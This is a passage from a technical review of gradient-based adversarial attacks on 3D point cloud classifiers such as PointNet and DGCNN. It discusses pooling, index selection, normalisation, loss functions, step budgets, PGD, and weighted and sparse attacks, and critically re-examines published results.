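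Their results on PointNet suggest that the remaining points substitute well for the deleted ones. Accuracy fell from 89.2% to 78.9% after 40 deletions and to 69.3% after 100, but the next 100 deletions lowered it only to 67.6%. Points that were irrelevant at first may have taken over the features of the deleted ones, although the ranking may also have become less accurate as the cloud thinned. Liu and colleagues similarly explain why PointNet often recovers when a defender deletes suspicious points. They argue that the attack could not move the points with zero gradients, so those points still trace the original shape.

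The coordinate gradient can also give a quick estimate of the effect of deleting a point. *DUP-Net* (2018) and *Understanding Key Point Cloud Features for Development Three-dimensional Adversarial Attacks* (2022) both describe a score that measures how the loss responds when a point moves towards the centre $x_c$ of the cloud, where it is unlikely to supply the maximum in many channels. The score depends on the inner product $(x_i-x_c)\cdot g_i$, so it is zero for every point whose gradient is zero. In the toy case, C would score zero, although it matters a great deal once A is deleted.

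Some evidence that attacks concentrate on critical points is weaker than it looks. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* uses an attack designed to change as few points as possible, and reports that about 50% of the points it selects are critical and 80% are critical or close to a critical point. If 42% of all points are critical, as in *Learning to Sample*, about 42% of randomly chosen points would be critical too. With that many critical points spread over a shape, most of the other points would also have one nearby.

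### Max, sum and median pooling

Max pooling is one of several ways to combine the points' features regardless of their order. *Robust Point Cloud Processing through Positional Embedding* (2023) points out that it is equivalent to summing each channel after setting all but its largest value to zero. Sum pooling keeps every value, and median pooling keeps only the middle one. In the backward pass, the gradient reaches exactly the values that the pooling kept.

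With the same three points and the same classifier, the arrows are as follows.

| Pooling | Pooled features | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | (1, 1) | (−0.358, 0) | (0, 0.119) | (0, 0) |
| Sum | (1.4, 1.4) | (−0.172, 0.057) | (−0.172, 0.057) | (−0.172, 0.057) |
| Median | (0.4, 0.4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.930, 0.310) |

Which gradients are zero matters more than how long the others are, because a real classifier would have different weights for each kind of pooling. With sum pooling, the attack moves every point. With median pooling, it moves only C, the one point it does not move with max pooling.

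Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, measured how fast PGD raises the loss of PointNet with different kinds of pooling. They trained the network normally with each kind, ran PGD from 100 random starting points and averaged the cross-entropy loss at every step. The attack needed many more steps to reach a high loss with median pooling than with max or sum pooling.

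They don't work out the mechanism in detail, but the toy case suggests one. However far C moves to the left, the median of the first coordinates cannot fall below 0, because B, which sits at 0, becomes the middle point. In a cloud of 1,024 points, the values next to the median are usually very close to it, so moving one point changes the pooled feature only slightly before another point replaces it. The attacker has to move many points in turn, and the gradient identifies only one or two per channel at a time.

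When an attack progresses slowly, a network can easily look more robust than it is. Sun and colleagues tested networks that they had also trained on attacked clouds. After a single FGSM step with a budget of 0.05, accuracy was 77.6% with median pooling and 44.4% with sum pooling. After 200 steps of PGD with the same budget, median pooling did worse, with 7.5% accuracy compared with 25.1% for sum pooling. In a separate test, accuracy with median pooling was still falling after 1,000 steps, while accuracy with the other versions had usually levelled off after 200.

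### Sampling, grouping and graphs

Some operations in PointNet++ and DGCNN select points. PointNet++ chooses ball centres by farthest point sampling and groups points around them, and DGCNN builds its graph by searching for nearest neighbours. These operations output indices, which are row numbers in the table of points. When a point moves slightly, each index either stays the same or jumps to another row, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

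The usual code avoids the problem by choosing the indices in the forward pass and holding them fixed in the backward pass. It differentiates through the coordinates and features of the chosen points, but not through the choice itself. This gradient is exact as long as no index changes, and the error appears when a step is long enough to change some of them.

Suppose a point sits at 0 on a line, with neighbours at 0.10 and −0.11, and the network uses the offset to the nearest neighbour, which is 0.10. If the attack moves that neighbour from 0.10 to 0.12, the fixed-index gradient predicts an offset of 0.12. But the neighbour at −0.11 is now the nearest, so the actual offset is −0.11, which has the opposite sign from the prediction.

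Farthest point sampling can spread such a change through the whole cloud, since each centre depends on all the centres chosen before it. If a program starts the sampling at the first row of the table, shuffling the rows can change the centres, the loss and each point's gradient. If it starts at a random point, two passes over the same cloud can give different gradients. In DGCNN, the later layers find neighbours in feature space, so two points can stop being neighbours there even if neither has moved much in physical space.

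PGD repairs part of the damage because it chooses the indices afresh at each step, but each gradient still belongs to the structure that existed before the step. Tao, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network*, call this a lagged gradient. They study networks that divide space into small cubes, called voxels, and compute only where a voxel contains at least one point. Let $o$ be 1 for an occupied voxel and 0 for an empty one, and let $c$ be the result the network would compute there. The voxel's output is $o\,c$, and the product rule gives

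$$\frac{\partial(o\,c)}{\partial x}=o\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial x}+c\,\frac{\partial o}{\partial x}$$

The ordinary gradient treats $o$ as a constant and drops the second term, so it misses the effect of the last point leaving a voxel or the first one entering. Tao and colleagues restore the term by replacing $o$ with a smooth function that falls from about 1 to about 0 across the voxel's boundary. They also include nearby empty voxels that a point could enter at the next step, which increases the number of voxels by about half. *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (2022), a later, broader version of the work, notes that the gradient becomes large near a boundary and drives the point quickly across it.

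Tao and colleagues tested the correction on scanned indoor scenes, where the networks label every point. They report that the overlap between predicted and true regions was on average about 20% lower under the corrected attack than under the uncorrected one. This is good evidence that the missing term matters in voxel networks, but it doesn't establish how much the term matters in PointNet++ or DGCNN, where moving a point changes the features directly even if all the indices stay the same.

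The evidence for those two networks is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found DGCNN more robust to their gradient attack than PointNet and PointNet++. They attribute this partly to "shattered gradients", meaning gradients that a non-differentiable or discontinuous step has made misleading, but they did not test this explanation, for example by freezing the graph. Sun and colleagues left both networks out of their pooling experiments because they expected the nearest-neighbour search to make training on attacked clouds ineffective.

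Attacks with ordinary gradients still succeed against both. Liu and colleagues' one-step attack fooled PointNet++ on 36.5% of ModelNet40 clouds, a smaller share than for PointNet, but their ten-step attack fooled it on 96.4%, a larger share than for PointNet. Index changes would produce this pattern, since only the longer attack can correct for them, but a more curved loss would also produce it.

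More recently, *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* reported a weighted gradient attack that has no special treatment for the graph. The attack fooled DGCNN on 99.7% of clouds from both ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN. It needed larger changes for DGCNN than for PointNet on ModelNet40 (an average L2 norm of 0.332 against 0.181), but smaller ones on ScanObjectNN (0.176 against 0.224). If the changing graph seriously hindered gradient attacks, one would expect DGCNN to be harder to fool on both datasets.

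A tester can check the gradient by comparing the predicted change in the loss, $\sum_i g_i\cdot\delta_i$, with the actual change after a step. If the two agree only for steps far shorter than the planned one, the gradient is unreliable at the planned length. Counting how many of the selected point indices changed between the passes before and after the step helps to show whether the selection of points causes the mismatch.

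### Re-centring and rescaling the attacked cloud

Many papers don't make clear whether the cloud is centred and scaled again after the attack, which can change the result. A deployed system would probably normalise every cloud it receives, including attacked ones.

Suppose a cloud fills the unit sphere and an attack moves one point out to a distance of 1.5 from the centre. If the program then rescales the cloud to fit the unit sphere, every other point moves inward by a third of its distance from the centre. The network receives a much smaller object with one stray point, so moving a single point has changed almost every coordinate. Normalisation can also cancel an attack. Re-centring undoes any shift that moves all the points by the same amount in the same direction, and rescaling undoes a uniform change in size, such as 1.6% growth.

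An attacker who knows about the normalisation can include it in the chain rule. Let $G_i$ be the arrow for point $i$ after centring. Centring subtracts the mean of all the points, so the arrow for the original coordinates is

$$g_i=G_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}G_k$$

With centring included, the gradients for all the points add up to zero, because shifting the whole cloud no longer changes the loss. A point that doesn't supply the maximum in any channel also gets a small gradient, because moving it shifts the centre and so changes the centred coordinates of every other point. The exception is when the gradients with respect to the centred coordinates average to zero.

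Rescaling divides every coordinate by the farthest point's distance from the origin, which is another maximum. Each point's gradient is divided by that distance, and the farthest point's gradient gains an extra term because that point alone sets the scale of the whole object. An attack that includes this step may therefore move the farthest point for a reason unrelated to its own features.

Either arrangement can be a fair test, as long as the gradient, the final classification and the limit on movement all use the same one. A tester who saves the attacked clouds and reloads them should check that the loading program doesn't normalise them again. Otherwise, the success rate will be measured on clouds that the attack never produced.

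### Cross-entropy or the margin

The remaining choice is the quantity to differentiate. Besides cross-entropy, many attacks use a margin loss that Carlini and Wagner devised for images. In the untargeted form used by *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker tries to reduce

$$M=\max\left(0,\;z_y-\max_{k\neq y}z_k+\kappa\right)$$

This is the correct class's lead over the strongest other class, plus a chosen margin $\kappa\ge 0$. For a targeted attack, Sun and colleagues instead reduce the strongest other class's lead over the target class.

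With only two classes, both losses give each point a gradient in the same direction as long as $M$ is above zero. Only the gradients' lengths differ, and these don't affect a step of fixed size. With more classes, the directions can differ as well. If the probabilities are 0.6 for the correct class and 0.3 and 0.1 for two others, cross-entropy pushes the three scores in the proportions −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The margin loss uses −1, 1 and 0, so among the wrong classes it targets only the closest rival. This is often the shortest way to a wrong answer, but the direction can change abruptly when another class becomes the closest rival.

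When the network is very confident, the derivatives of cross-entropy shrink along with the probability of the wrong classes. With two classes, once the correct class leads by about 17 in score, single-precision arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that should lower that score becomes zero. The margin's derivatives remain −1 and 1 however large the lead is. *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (2021) also criticizes raw gradients for saturating, and uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

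After the label has changed, cross-entropy keeps pushing the cloud deeper into the wrong class and may enlarge the perturbation needlessly. The margin loss is zero once the rival class leads by $\kappa$, so the points stop moving, which suits a search for the smallest successful perturbation. A larger $\kappa$ gives some safety margin if the cloud must also fool another network or stay misclassified after further processing.

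Zhang and colleagues lower the probability $p_y$ directly instead of using either loss. For the cross-entropy loss $L$, $\nabla p_y=-p_y\,\nabla L$, so the two gradients point in opposite directions. Subtracting a step along $\nabla p_y$ therefore moves the points in the same direction as adding one along $\nabla L$. They also divide the gradient by its length, which removes the factor $p_y$, so apart from rounding errors their step is the same as a normalized cross-entropy step.

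Little direct evidence shows which loss works better for point clouds. Sun and colleagues use cross-entropy in PGD and the margin in a separate optimisation attack, but the two attacks differ in their goals and limits. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* uses only the margin. A careful tester can run both losses with the same steps and budget, and count a cloud as misclassified if either succeeds. Even both losses may not be enough against a network with a built-in defence. Sun and colleagues cut the accuracy of one such version of PointNet++ from 15.4% to 2.1% by adding the defence's own training loss to the cross-entropy attack.

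## Choosing the step, the budget and the number of iterations

The length of a gradient depends on the loss and on how confident the network is, so an attacker cannot use it directly as a distance. Liu and colleagues describe three rules for turning gradients into displacements, which fix the size of the change to each coordinate, to each point or to the whole cloud.

### Three ways to scale a step

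Take a point whose gradient $g_i$ is (0.03, −0.04, 0), with length 0.05, in a cloud whose whole gradient has norm 0.5.

| Step | Displacement of point $i$ | Budget $\epsilon$ | Result | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ | 0.05 | (0.05, −0.05, 0) | 0.071 |
| Per-point | $\epsilon\,g_i/\lVert g_i\rVert_2$ | 0.05 | (0.03, −0.04, 0) | 0.05 |
| Whole-cloud | $\epsilon\,g_i/\sqrt{\sum_j\lVert g_j\rVert_2^2}$ | 1 | (0.06, −0.08, 0) | 0.1 |

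The per-point result equals the gradient only because the gradient's length happens to match the budget. Liu and colleagues call the per-point step the "normalized gradient L2 method" and the whole-cloud step the "gradient L2 method". Many later papers use similar names.

If the loss were linear, each step would raise it as much as that step's own norm limit allows, by the same argument as for FGSM on images. The result of comparing steps therefore depends on which norm the tester uses to measure the budget, since each step has an advantage under its own norm.

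How far the sign step moves a point depends on the object's orientation. With a budget of 0.05 and a gradient along the x axis, the point moves by 0.05. If the object is turned by 45 degrees about the vertical axis and the gradient turns with it, the gradient has two equal nonzero coordinates and the point moves by 0.071. If the gradient pointed along a diagonal between all three axes, the point would move by 0.087.

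The sign step can also point well away from the gradient, because it has only 26 possible directions, or eight if no coordinate of the gradient is exactly zero. At a point on a tabletop with gradient (0.001, 0.001, 0.05), which is almost straight up, the sign step moves equally far along every axis, about 53 degrees away from the gradient. The per-point and whole-cloud steps always point along the gradient and rotate with it. For this reason Liu and colleagues mostly set the sign step aside, although the iterative versions of all three steps had similar success in their preliminary tests.

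Whole-cloud steps produce outliers because they move each point in proportion to the length of its gradient. If another point in the example cloud has a gradient of length 0.4, a step with a budget of 1 moves it by 0.8, or 40% of the diameter of a unit sphere. PointNet's gradients are uneven, so a few points can easily take up most of the budget.

Per-point steps avoid this, but they move a barely sensitive point as far as a very sensitive one. A point whose gradient has length 0.00001 still moves by 0.05. A point with a gradient of exactly zero has no direction to follow, so the program must leave it in place rather than divide by zero.

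### Converting between budgets

Budgets for different steps can be compared through the largest movement they permit. With $N$ points, a limit of $\epsilon$ on each coordinate lets one point move by up to $\sqrt{3}\,\epsilon$ and the whole cloud by up to $\sqrt{3N}\,\epsilon$. A limit of $\epsilon$ on each point lets the whole cloud move by up to $\sqrt{N}\,\epsilon$. For 1,024 points:

| Budget | Farthest one point can move | Largest L2 norm of the whole cloud |
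|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per coordinate | 0.087 | 2.77 |
| 0.05 per point | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 1 for the whole cloud | 1 | 1 |

The conversion gives only upper limits. After a single per-point step with a budget of 0.05, Liu and colleagues measured an average norm of 1.2, below the limit of 1.6. Moving 576 points the full distance would give this figure, since √576 × 0.05 = 1.2. The other 448 points presumably had zero gradients. This is an inference from a rounded average, but it fits the expectation that somewhat more than 429 points can move at the start in the full version of PointNet.

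Whole-cloud budgets are hard to interpret unless the tester also gives the number of points. A budget of 1, shared equally, would let each of 1,024 points move by 0.031, but each of 2,048 points by only 0.022. In some of their attacks, Sun and colleagues scale the whole-cloud budget to the number of points by setting it to $\delta\sqrt{3N}$, where $\delta$ is 0.08, 0.16 or 0.32. Here $\delta$ is a single number, the root-mean-square change per coordinate. For 1,024 points, a $\delta$ of 0.08 corresponds to a whole-cloud norm of 4.43. Unlike the limit of 0.05 per coordinate that they use elsewhere, this budget lets a few points take most of the change.

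The scale of the cloud matters as much as the norm. *The art of defense* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) uses budgets from 0.05 to 0.40 for coordinates between 0 and 1. In a cube from −1 to 1, the same relative movements would correspond to budgets of 0.1 to 0.8.

No study of human perception has established the right budget. Sun and colleagues say they chose a budget of 0.05 empirically for this reason, and that people can still recognise the objects. On a unit sphere with 1,024 random points, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is about 0.055, so a movement of 0.05 takes a point most of the way to its neighbour. On a thin chair leg or a lamp's cable, it could take the point through to the other side.

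An attack on an undefended network may also need far less than 0.05. Sun and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD on PointNet with four different per-coordinate budgets. The network's accuracy fell from 88.3% on clean clouds as follows.

| Budget per coordinate | PointNet's adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1% |
| 0.025 | 3.5% |
| 0.05 | 1.3% |
| 0.075 | 0.0% |

At a budget of 0.01, no point can move farther than 0.017, and the whole-cloud norm cannot exceed 0.55. Almost all the damage already occurs at this budget. A tester who reports only the result at 0.05 would therefore learn very little about which of two undefended networks is easier to fool. Testing smaller budgets, or finding the smallest successful budget for each cloud, would distinguish the networks better.

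### PGD as a procedure

PGD can use any of the three steps. The step size $\alpha$ replaces $\epsilon$ in the formulas above, and $\epsilon$ limits the total displacement.

1. Fix the scale of the cloud, the budget $\epsilon$, the step size $\alpha$, the number of iterations $T$ and the number of random starts.
2. Draw a random displacement within the budget and add it to the clean cloud.
3. Compute the gradient at the current cloud, choosing sampled points and neighbours afresh.
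4. Move the points by a sign, per-point or whole-cloud step of size $\alpha$.
5. Subtract the clean cloud from the result to get the total displacement, and project that displacement back into the budget.
6. Classify the projected cloud. If the label is wrong, save the cloud and stop. Otherwise go back to step 3, up to $T$ times.
7. If no iteration succeeds, try again from a new random start.

The projection in step 5 depends on the budget:

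| Budget on | Projection |
|---|---|
| Each coordinate | Clip every coordinate of the displacement to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ |
| Each point | $\delta_i\leftarrow\min(1,\ \epsilon/\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2)\,\delta_i$ |
| The whole cloud | $\delta\leftarrow\min(1,\ \epsilon/\lVert\delta\rVert_2)\,\delta$ |

Displacements already within the budget stay as they are. The last two projections shorten a displacement without changing its direction, whereas clipping coordinates can change the direction. An attack can also combine a step with a different type of budget, such as whole-cloud steps with a limit on each point. This favours the most sensitive points early on but still stops any of them from leaving the object.

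On point clouds, the random start also moves points with zero gradients, which would otherwise stay in place until they become critical. In *Less Is More*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that on PointNet with ModelNet40, the repeated gradient attack IFGM changed an average of 670 of the 1,024 points, while PGD changed 1,003. On DGCNN, where more points have nonzero gradients, both attacks changed all 1,024.

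Random starts make the test stronger because the attack can find points that the current critical points would otherwise have hidden. They also add noise across the surface, and a point that never receives a gradient keeps its random displacement to the end. If the attacked clouds need to be smooth, it may be better to start from the clean cloud or draw the start from a much smaller range. With any random start, it is useful to count how many clouds the network misclassifies before the first gradient step, because a uniform draw with a limit of 0.05 per coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.029, which is more than the jitter of 0.02 in PointNet's training.

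When to stop depends on the purpose of the attack. Stopping at the first wrong label keeps the change small, and one misclassified cloud within the budget is enough for the attack to count as successful. If the attack runs for all $T$ iterations to seek a more confident wrong answer, the program should still save any earlier misclassified clouds within the budget, because a later step can restore the correct label.

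### Step size and number of iterations

Steps that are too large jump back and forth across the budget, while steps that are too small may never reach its edge. Sun and colleagues set the step size to a tenth of the budget, or to the budget divided by the number of steps if there are fewer than ten, so that PGD can reach the largest displacement allowed.

From the clean cloud, ten sign steps of $\epsilon/10$ in the same direction cover the whole budget. After a random start, a coordinate may begin at $-\epsilon$ and have to reach $+\epsilon$, which takes twenty such steps. Seven steps of $\epsilon/7$ would only return it to its position in the clean cloud. It is therefore useful to check that $\alpha T$ is at least $2\epsilon$, with some extra steps for changes of direction.

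Zhang and colleagues set the step size of their repeated sign attack to $\epsilon/T$, whatever the number of steps $T$. The steps together can never exceed the budget $\epsilon$, so no projection is needed. However, a coordinate reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout, and a single step in the opposite direction leaves it $2\epsilon/T$ short.

Results from Sun and colleagues suggest that this can weaken an attack considerably. They attacked nine versions of PointNet with different pooling, all trained on attacked clouds, using 200 steps and a budget of 0.05. BIM, which starts from the clean cloud and takes steps of $\epsilon/200$, left the max-pooling version with 24.3% accuracy. PGD, which uses a random start and steps of $\epsilon/10$, left it with 16.1%. PGD was the stronger attack on all nine versions, by between 6.5 and 18.9 percentage points.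 Since the attacks differ in both the start and the step size, it is unclear from these results which matters more.

Momentum is another way to use many steps. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attacker keeps a running sum:

$$m^{t+1}=\mu\,m^{t}+\frac{\nabla L(x^t)}{\lVert\nabla L(x^t)\rVert_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m^{t+1})$$

Here $\mu$ determines how quickly old gradients fade, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all the coordinates. (Zhang and colleagues print a minus sign before the step, which is right for a loss that the attacker wants to lower.) Accumulating gradients is meant to steady the direction of the step. With max pooling, a point's past nonzero gradients also stay in the accumulated gradient after the point has stopped being critical, so the sign step can keep moving it by the full $\alpha$.

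In the tests by Sun and colleagues, adding momentum to the attack lowered the max-pooling network's accuracy only slightly, from 24.3% to 23.5%. It lowered accuracy much more with median pooling (23.3% to 14.5%), but it weakened the attack on sum pooling, where accuracy rose from 33.5% to 37.5%. There is no reason to expect momentum to replace a larger step or more iterations.

The right number of iterations depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues found that the success of the iterative attack rose with the number of steps on both PointNet and DGCNN. The simplest way to choose the number is to keep the step size fixed and double the number of steps until the result stops changing. If $\alpha$ is set to $\epsilon/T$, doubling $T$ also halves the step size, so either change could explain a difference in the result.

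### The results from 2019

Liu and colleagues attacked only clouds that the networks classified correctly. They used a budget of 1 for whole-cloud steps and 0.05 for per-point steps, and took either one step or ten. They tested all 40 classes of ModelNet40 and also 16 hand-picked classes with more distinctive shapes, because some of the 40, such as chair and stool, are hard even for people to tell apart.

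| Attack | PointNet, 40 classes | PointNet++, 40 classes | PointNet, 16 classes | Average L2 norm, PointNet, 16 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole-cloud step | 58.8% | 36.5% | 39.8% | 1.0 |
| Ten whole-cloud steps | 90.1% | 96.4% | 74.2% | 0.6 |
| One per-point step | 40.0% | 31.0% | 14.1% | 1.2 |
| Ten per-point steps | 88.1% | 96.6% | 64.5% | 0.7 |

The percentages are attack success rates. These figures are mainly of historical interest, since current attacks with more iterations come close to 100% on the same networks. But they show how much repetition matters, since ten steps fooled far more clouds than one while changing them less.

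The average norm was only 0.6, so the program probably used smaller steps than those in the printed formula for the repeated attack. That formula adds a step of the full $\epsilon$ each time and has no projection, so ten whole-cloud steps could produce a norm of 10. Ten steps of 0.1 in a straight line would give 1.0, or less if the points changed direction or the program stopped early.

With a single step, the whole-cloud rule succeeded more often than the per-point rule and moved the points less in total. This follows from the linear argument when total movement is the measure, because the whole-cloud step moves points furthest where the gradient is largest. After ten steps, its advantage shrank to two percentage points on the 40 classes but was still almost ten on the 16 distinctive ones. Per-point steps are a sensible default when stray points are a concern, since they are only slightly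 less successful on the standard benchmark.

The drop from 40 classes to 16 suggests that untargeted attacks can succeed by confusing similar classes. Some of the 90.1% may be chairs that became stools, a mistake a person could make with the clean cloud. Targeted attacks rule out such easy successes if the target class is different enough. Liu and colleagues ran ten whole-cloud steps with a larger budget of 5 on every pair of the 16 classes. On average, 79.6% of these attacks succeeded, and the network gave the wrong label with 97.0% confidence. A whole-cloud norm of 5 would move every point by 0.156 if spread equally, so these changes are not small.

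### Fooling another network

An attack transfers if clouds made to fool one network also fool another. This matters to a black-box attacker, who may make the clouds using a substitute network. Liu and colleagues tested clouds that had fooled PointNet on PointNet++, and vice versa, and found that attacks with one whole-cloud step transferred better than attacks with ten.

| From | To | One step | Ten steps |
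|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | PointNet++ | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| PointNet++ | PointNet | 29.3% | 10.0% |

The usual explanation, which comes from work on images, is that many steps fit the attack too closely to the network that supplied the gradients. A single step can use only the broad slope of the loss, which that network may share with the network under attack.

Two other differences could produce the same pattern. The single step moved the points farther, with an average norm on PointNet of 1.0, against 0.6 for ten steps. The percentages also count only the clouds that fooled the original network. With ten steps, 74.2% of the clouds fooled PointNet, including many that did not fool it with one step, and these harder cases may be the ones that fail to transfer.

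Measured over all the attacked clouds, however, stopping after one step only slightly increases the number that fool the second network. One step fooled PointNet on 39.8% of the clouds, and 30.6% of those also fooled PointNet++, which is about 12.2% of the total. For ten steps, the total is 10.9%. In the other direction, the totals are 10.6% for one step and 9.2% for ten. A fair test of the overfitting explanation would need attacks with equal norms, starting from the same clouds.

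### Weighting the gradients

The sign and per-point steps move every point with a nonzero gradient about the same distance. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* criticises this as wasteful, because a point that hardly affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. In an attack with a fixed step of 0.007, returning some randomly chosen points to their original positions made the change harder to see.

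Its first remedy, WAAttack, gives each point a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\omega_i=\frac{\lVert g_i\rVert_2}{\max_j\lVert g_j\rVert_2+c},\qquad x'_i\leftarrow x'_i-\eta\,\omega_i\,\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert_2}$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The sign before $\eta$ is negative because the attack lowers a margin loss. If $\eta$ is 0.007 and the largest gradient in a cloud has length 0.4, the point with that gradient moves by 0.007. A point with a gradient of length 0.05 moves by about 0.0009, whereas a per-point step would move both by 0.007.

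Apart from $c$, the two lengths of $g_i$ cancel, and the displacement is $g_i$ multiplied by $\eta$ and divided by the largest gradient length. This is a whole-cloud step with a different overall length, so the weights divide the movement among the points exactly as the 2019 rule did. WAAttack adds a limit on the most sensitive point, which can move by no more than $\eta$ in one iteration. That reduces the risk of outliers, but the same point can still have the largest gradient many times in a row.

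In the paper's current version, the printed formula and the text around it disagree about the denominator, so anyone who programs the attack should check the code. The supplement compares three candidates on DGCNN:

| Denominator | Success | Average L2 norm | Time per cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gradients' sizes (L1) | 64.1% | 0.240 | 0.95 s |
| L2 norm | 93.3% | 0.279 | 0.49 s |
| Largest value (L∞) | 99.7% | 0.322 | 0.24 s |

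The paper concludes that dividing by the largest value offers the best compromise. But within one iteration the denominator is the same for every point, so the choice of denominator changes only the overall step length, not the proportions in which the points move. The L1 norm is the largest of the three denominators, so it gives the shortest steps. Short steps would explain the lower success, smaller changes and longer running times. A larger $\eta$ with the L1 or L2 denominator might well have produced a very similar attack.

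WAAttack also adapts $\eta$ to each cloud. In an earlier version of the paper, the attack first ran with the smallest step, 0.007, and stopped if that succeeded. Otherwise, it used a binary search to find the smallest step that worked, trying up to five values between 0.007 and 0.07. This search relies on larger steps succeeding whenever smaller ones do, which may not be true on a curved loss. Each trial could take 50 iterations, so hard clouds required several times as much computation as easy ones.

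The current version also starts at 0.007 but changes the step during the attack. A coefficient controls how sensitive the change is, and the paper sets it to 2 because larger values saved little time and distorted the shape more. The starting step had a stronger effect. Larger starting steps increased both the success rate and the Chamfer distance, and smaller ones made the attack much slower.

### Attacking part of the cloud

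SubAttack, from the same paper, moves only some of the points. The earlier version converts each point's coordinates to text, hashes the text and uses the hash modulo $K$ to assign the point to one of $K$ subsets. The network classifies each subset separately. If the most common prediction is the correct label, the attack keeps the subsets that received it and treats them as the important ones.

It then attacks every combination of these subsets and the full cloud, leaving the other points in place. It keeps the successful result with the lowest combined score for the Chamfer distance, the Hausdorff distance and the L2 norm, weighted 100, 100 and 10. Each additional important subset doubles the number of clouds to attack, so the earlier version limits $K$ to four, which still means up to 16 attacks on one shape.

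The number of subsets also affects what the selection can detect. Splitting 1,024 points into four subsets leaves about 256 in each, which is often enough for PointNet to classify the object. With many more subsets, each would be too sparse to recognise, and a wrong label would then reflect the number of missing points rather than their importance.

The current version draws the subsets at random for each attack. It reports that this gives higher success, smaller changes and shorter running times than a fixed grouping, and attributes the gains to the variety of the subsets. On DGCNN with ModelNet40, success had little room to improve, rising from 99.7% with WAAttack to 100%.

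Both ways of forming subsets scatter each subset over the entire object, so neither directly concentrates on critical regions of the shape, although the paper describes SubAttack as a way to do so. If the attack moves one subset of four, a typical moving point has mostly stationary neighbours. The total displacement may be smaller, but the selection does nothing to keep the surface smooth.

### Moving only a few points

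Sparse attacks limit how many points move rather than how far they move. Liu and colleagues tested an early one, adapted from the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) for images. At each of ten iterations, it picks the point whose movement would most lower the correct class's score while raising the others, and shifts all three of its coordinates by 0.5. It fooled PointNet on 56.4% of the ModelNet40 clouds but PointNet++ on only 9.8%. The average perturbation norm was 2.6 on the 16 classes, about what nine points would give if each moved once by 0.87, nearly the radius of the unit sphere that contains the cloud. Liu and colleagues think PointNet++ resists the attack because it groups nearby points and can ignore one that has moved far away.

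Later methods choose the points more carefully. *Shape Prior Guided Attack* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses prior information about the shape to make the perturbation sparser. Tang and colleagues argue that such methods still evaluate each point separately, although two points may have a strong effect only when they move together. Their attack, sparse and cooperative perturbation (SCP), uses second derivatives to try to find such groups.

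SCP first ranks the points by the length of their gradients and keeps the top 256. It then builds a group one point at a time. Let $A$ be the table of second derivatives for the points already in the group, $C$ the 3 × 3 table for a candidate and $B$ the table that describes how the candidate and the group affect each other. The candidate joins if the smallest eigenvalue of

$$C-B^{\top}A^{-1}B$$

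is above −0.000001. Apart from this small tolerance, the test ensures that the loss curves upward in every direction in which the group can move. Finally, SCP moves the selected points with an optimiser like the one Xiang and colleagues used, with 500 steps in each of ten rounds, and penalises large changes.

On PointNet with ModelNet40, SCP succeeded on every cloud and moved 34 points on average, while the attack from *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* moved 36 and succeeded on 89.4% of clouds. The gap was wider on DGCNN, where SCP moved 62 points and succeeded on every cloud, while the older attack moved 138 and succeeded on 73.6%. Tang and colleagues also limited the size of the group on PointNet. The last column below is calculated, and gives the distance each point would move if all moved equally far.

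| Points moved | Success | L2 norm | Distance per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.8% | 0.449 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 98.0% | 0.440 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 98.7% | 0.443 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 99.2% | 0.476 | 0.11 |
| about 30 | 100% | 0.521 | about 0.09 |

Moving two points is enough to fool PointNet on most clouds, even though the network tolerates the loss of half its points. But those two points have to move far and would probably be easy to see. Moving more points lets each one move less, while the total norm of the perturbation stays almost constant.

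It is less certain that cooperation explains the success. Tang and colleagues call points cooperative if the loss for a weighted mixture of their displacements is higher than the weighted average of the losses when each moves alone. They state that a convex loss guarantees this, but a convex loss actually guarantees that the mixture's loss is no higher than the average. The slip may be harmless, since the attack minimises this loss and a lower value for the mixture helps the attacker.

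A more serious problem is that upward curvature is not the same as cooperation. Suppose one point moves by $a$, another by $b$, and the loss changes by $a^2+b^2$. This passes the test, yet the effect of moving both points is just the sum of their separate effects. If the loss instead changes by $-ab$, moving either point alone does nothing, but moving both lowers the loss. This cooperation fails the test. Comparing SCP with an attack on the same number of points, chosen only by gradient length, would show what the test contributes. Tang and colleagues compare their step-by-step selection only with a slower one that uses the full matrix of second derivatives, and both give almost the same results.

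Moving fewer points does not always reduce the total movement. On PointNet, SCP had an L2 norm of 0.521, compared with 1.195 for IFGM and 2.804 for PGD, though Tang and colleagues set each attack to reach its highest success rate, which puts methods that don't minimise the change at a disadvantage. On Mamba3D, a newer network, SCP moved 49 points but had a larger norm than IFGM, which moved all 1,024 (1.010 against 0.854). On DGCNN, SCP moved 62 points with a norm of 1.378, or about 0.18 per point, which is roughly three times the average distance between neighbouring points on a unit sphere.

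## Keeping the moved points on the surface

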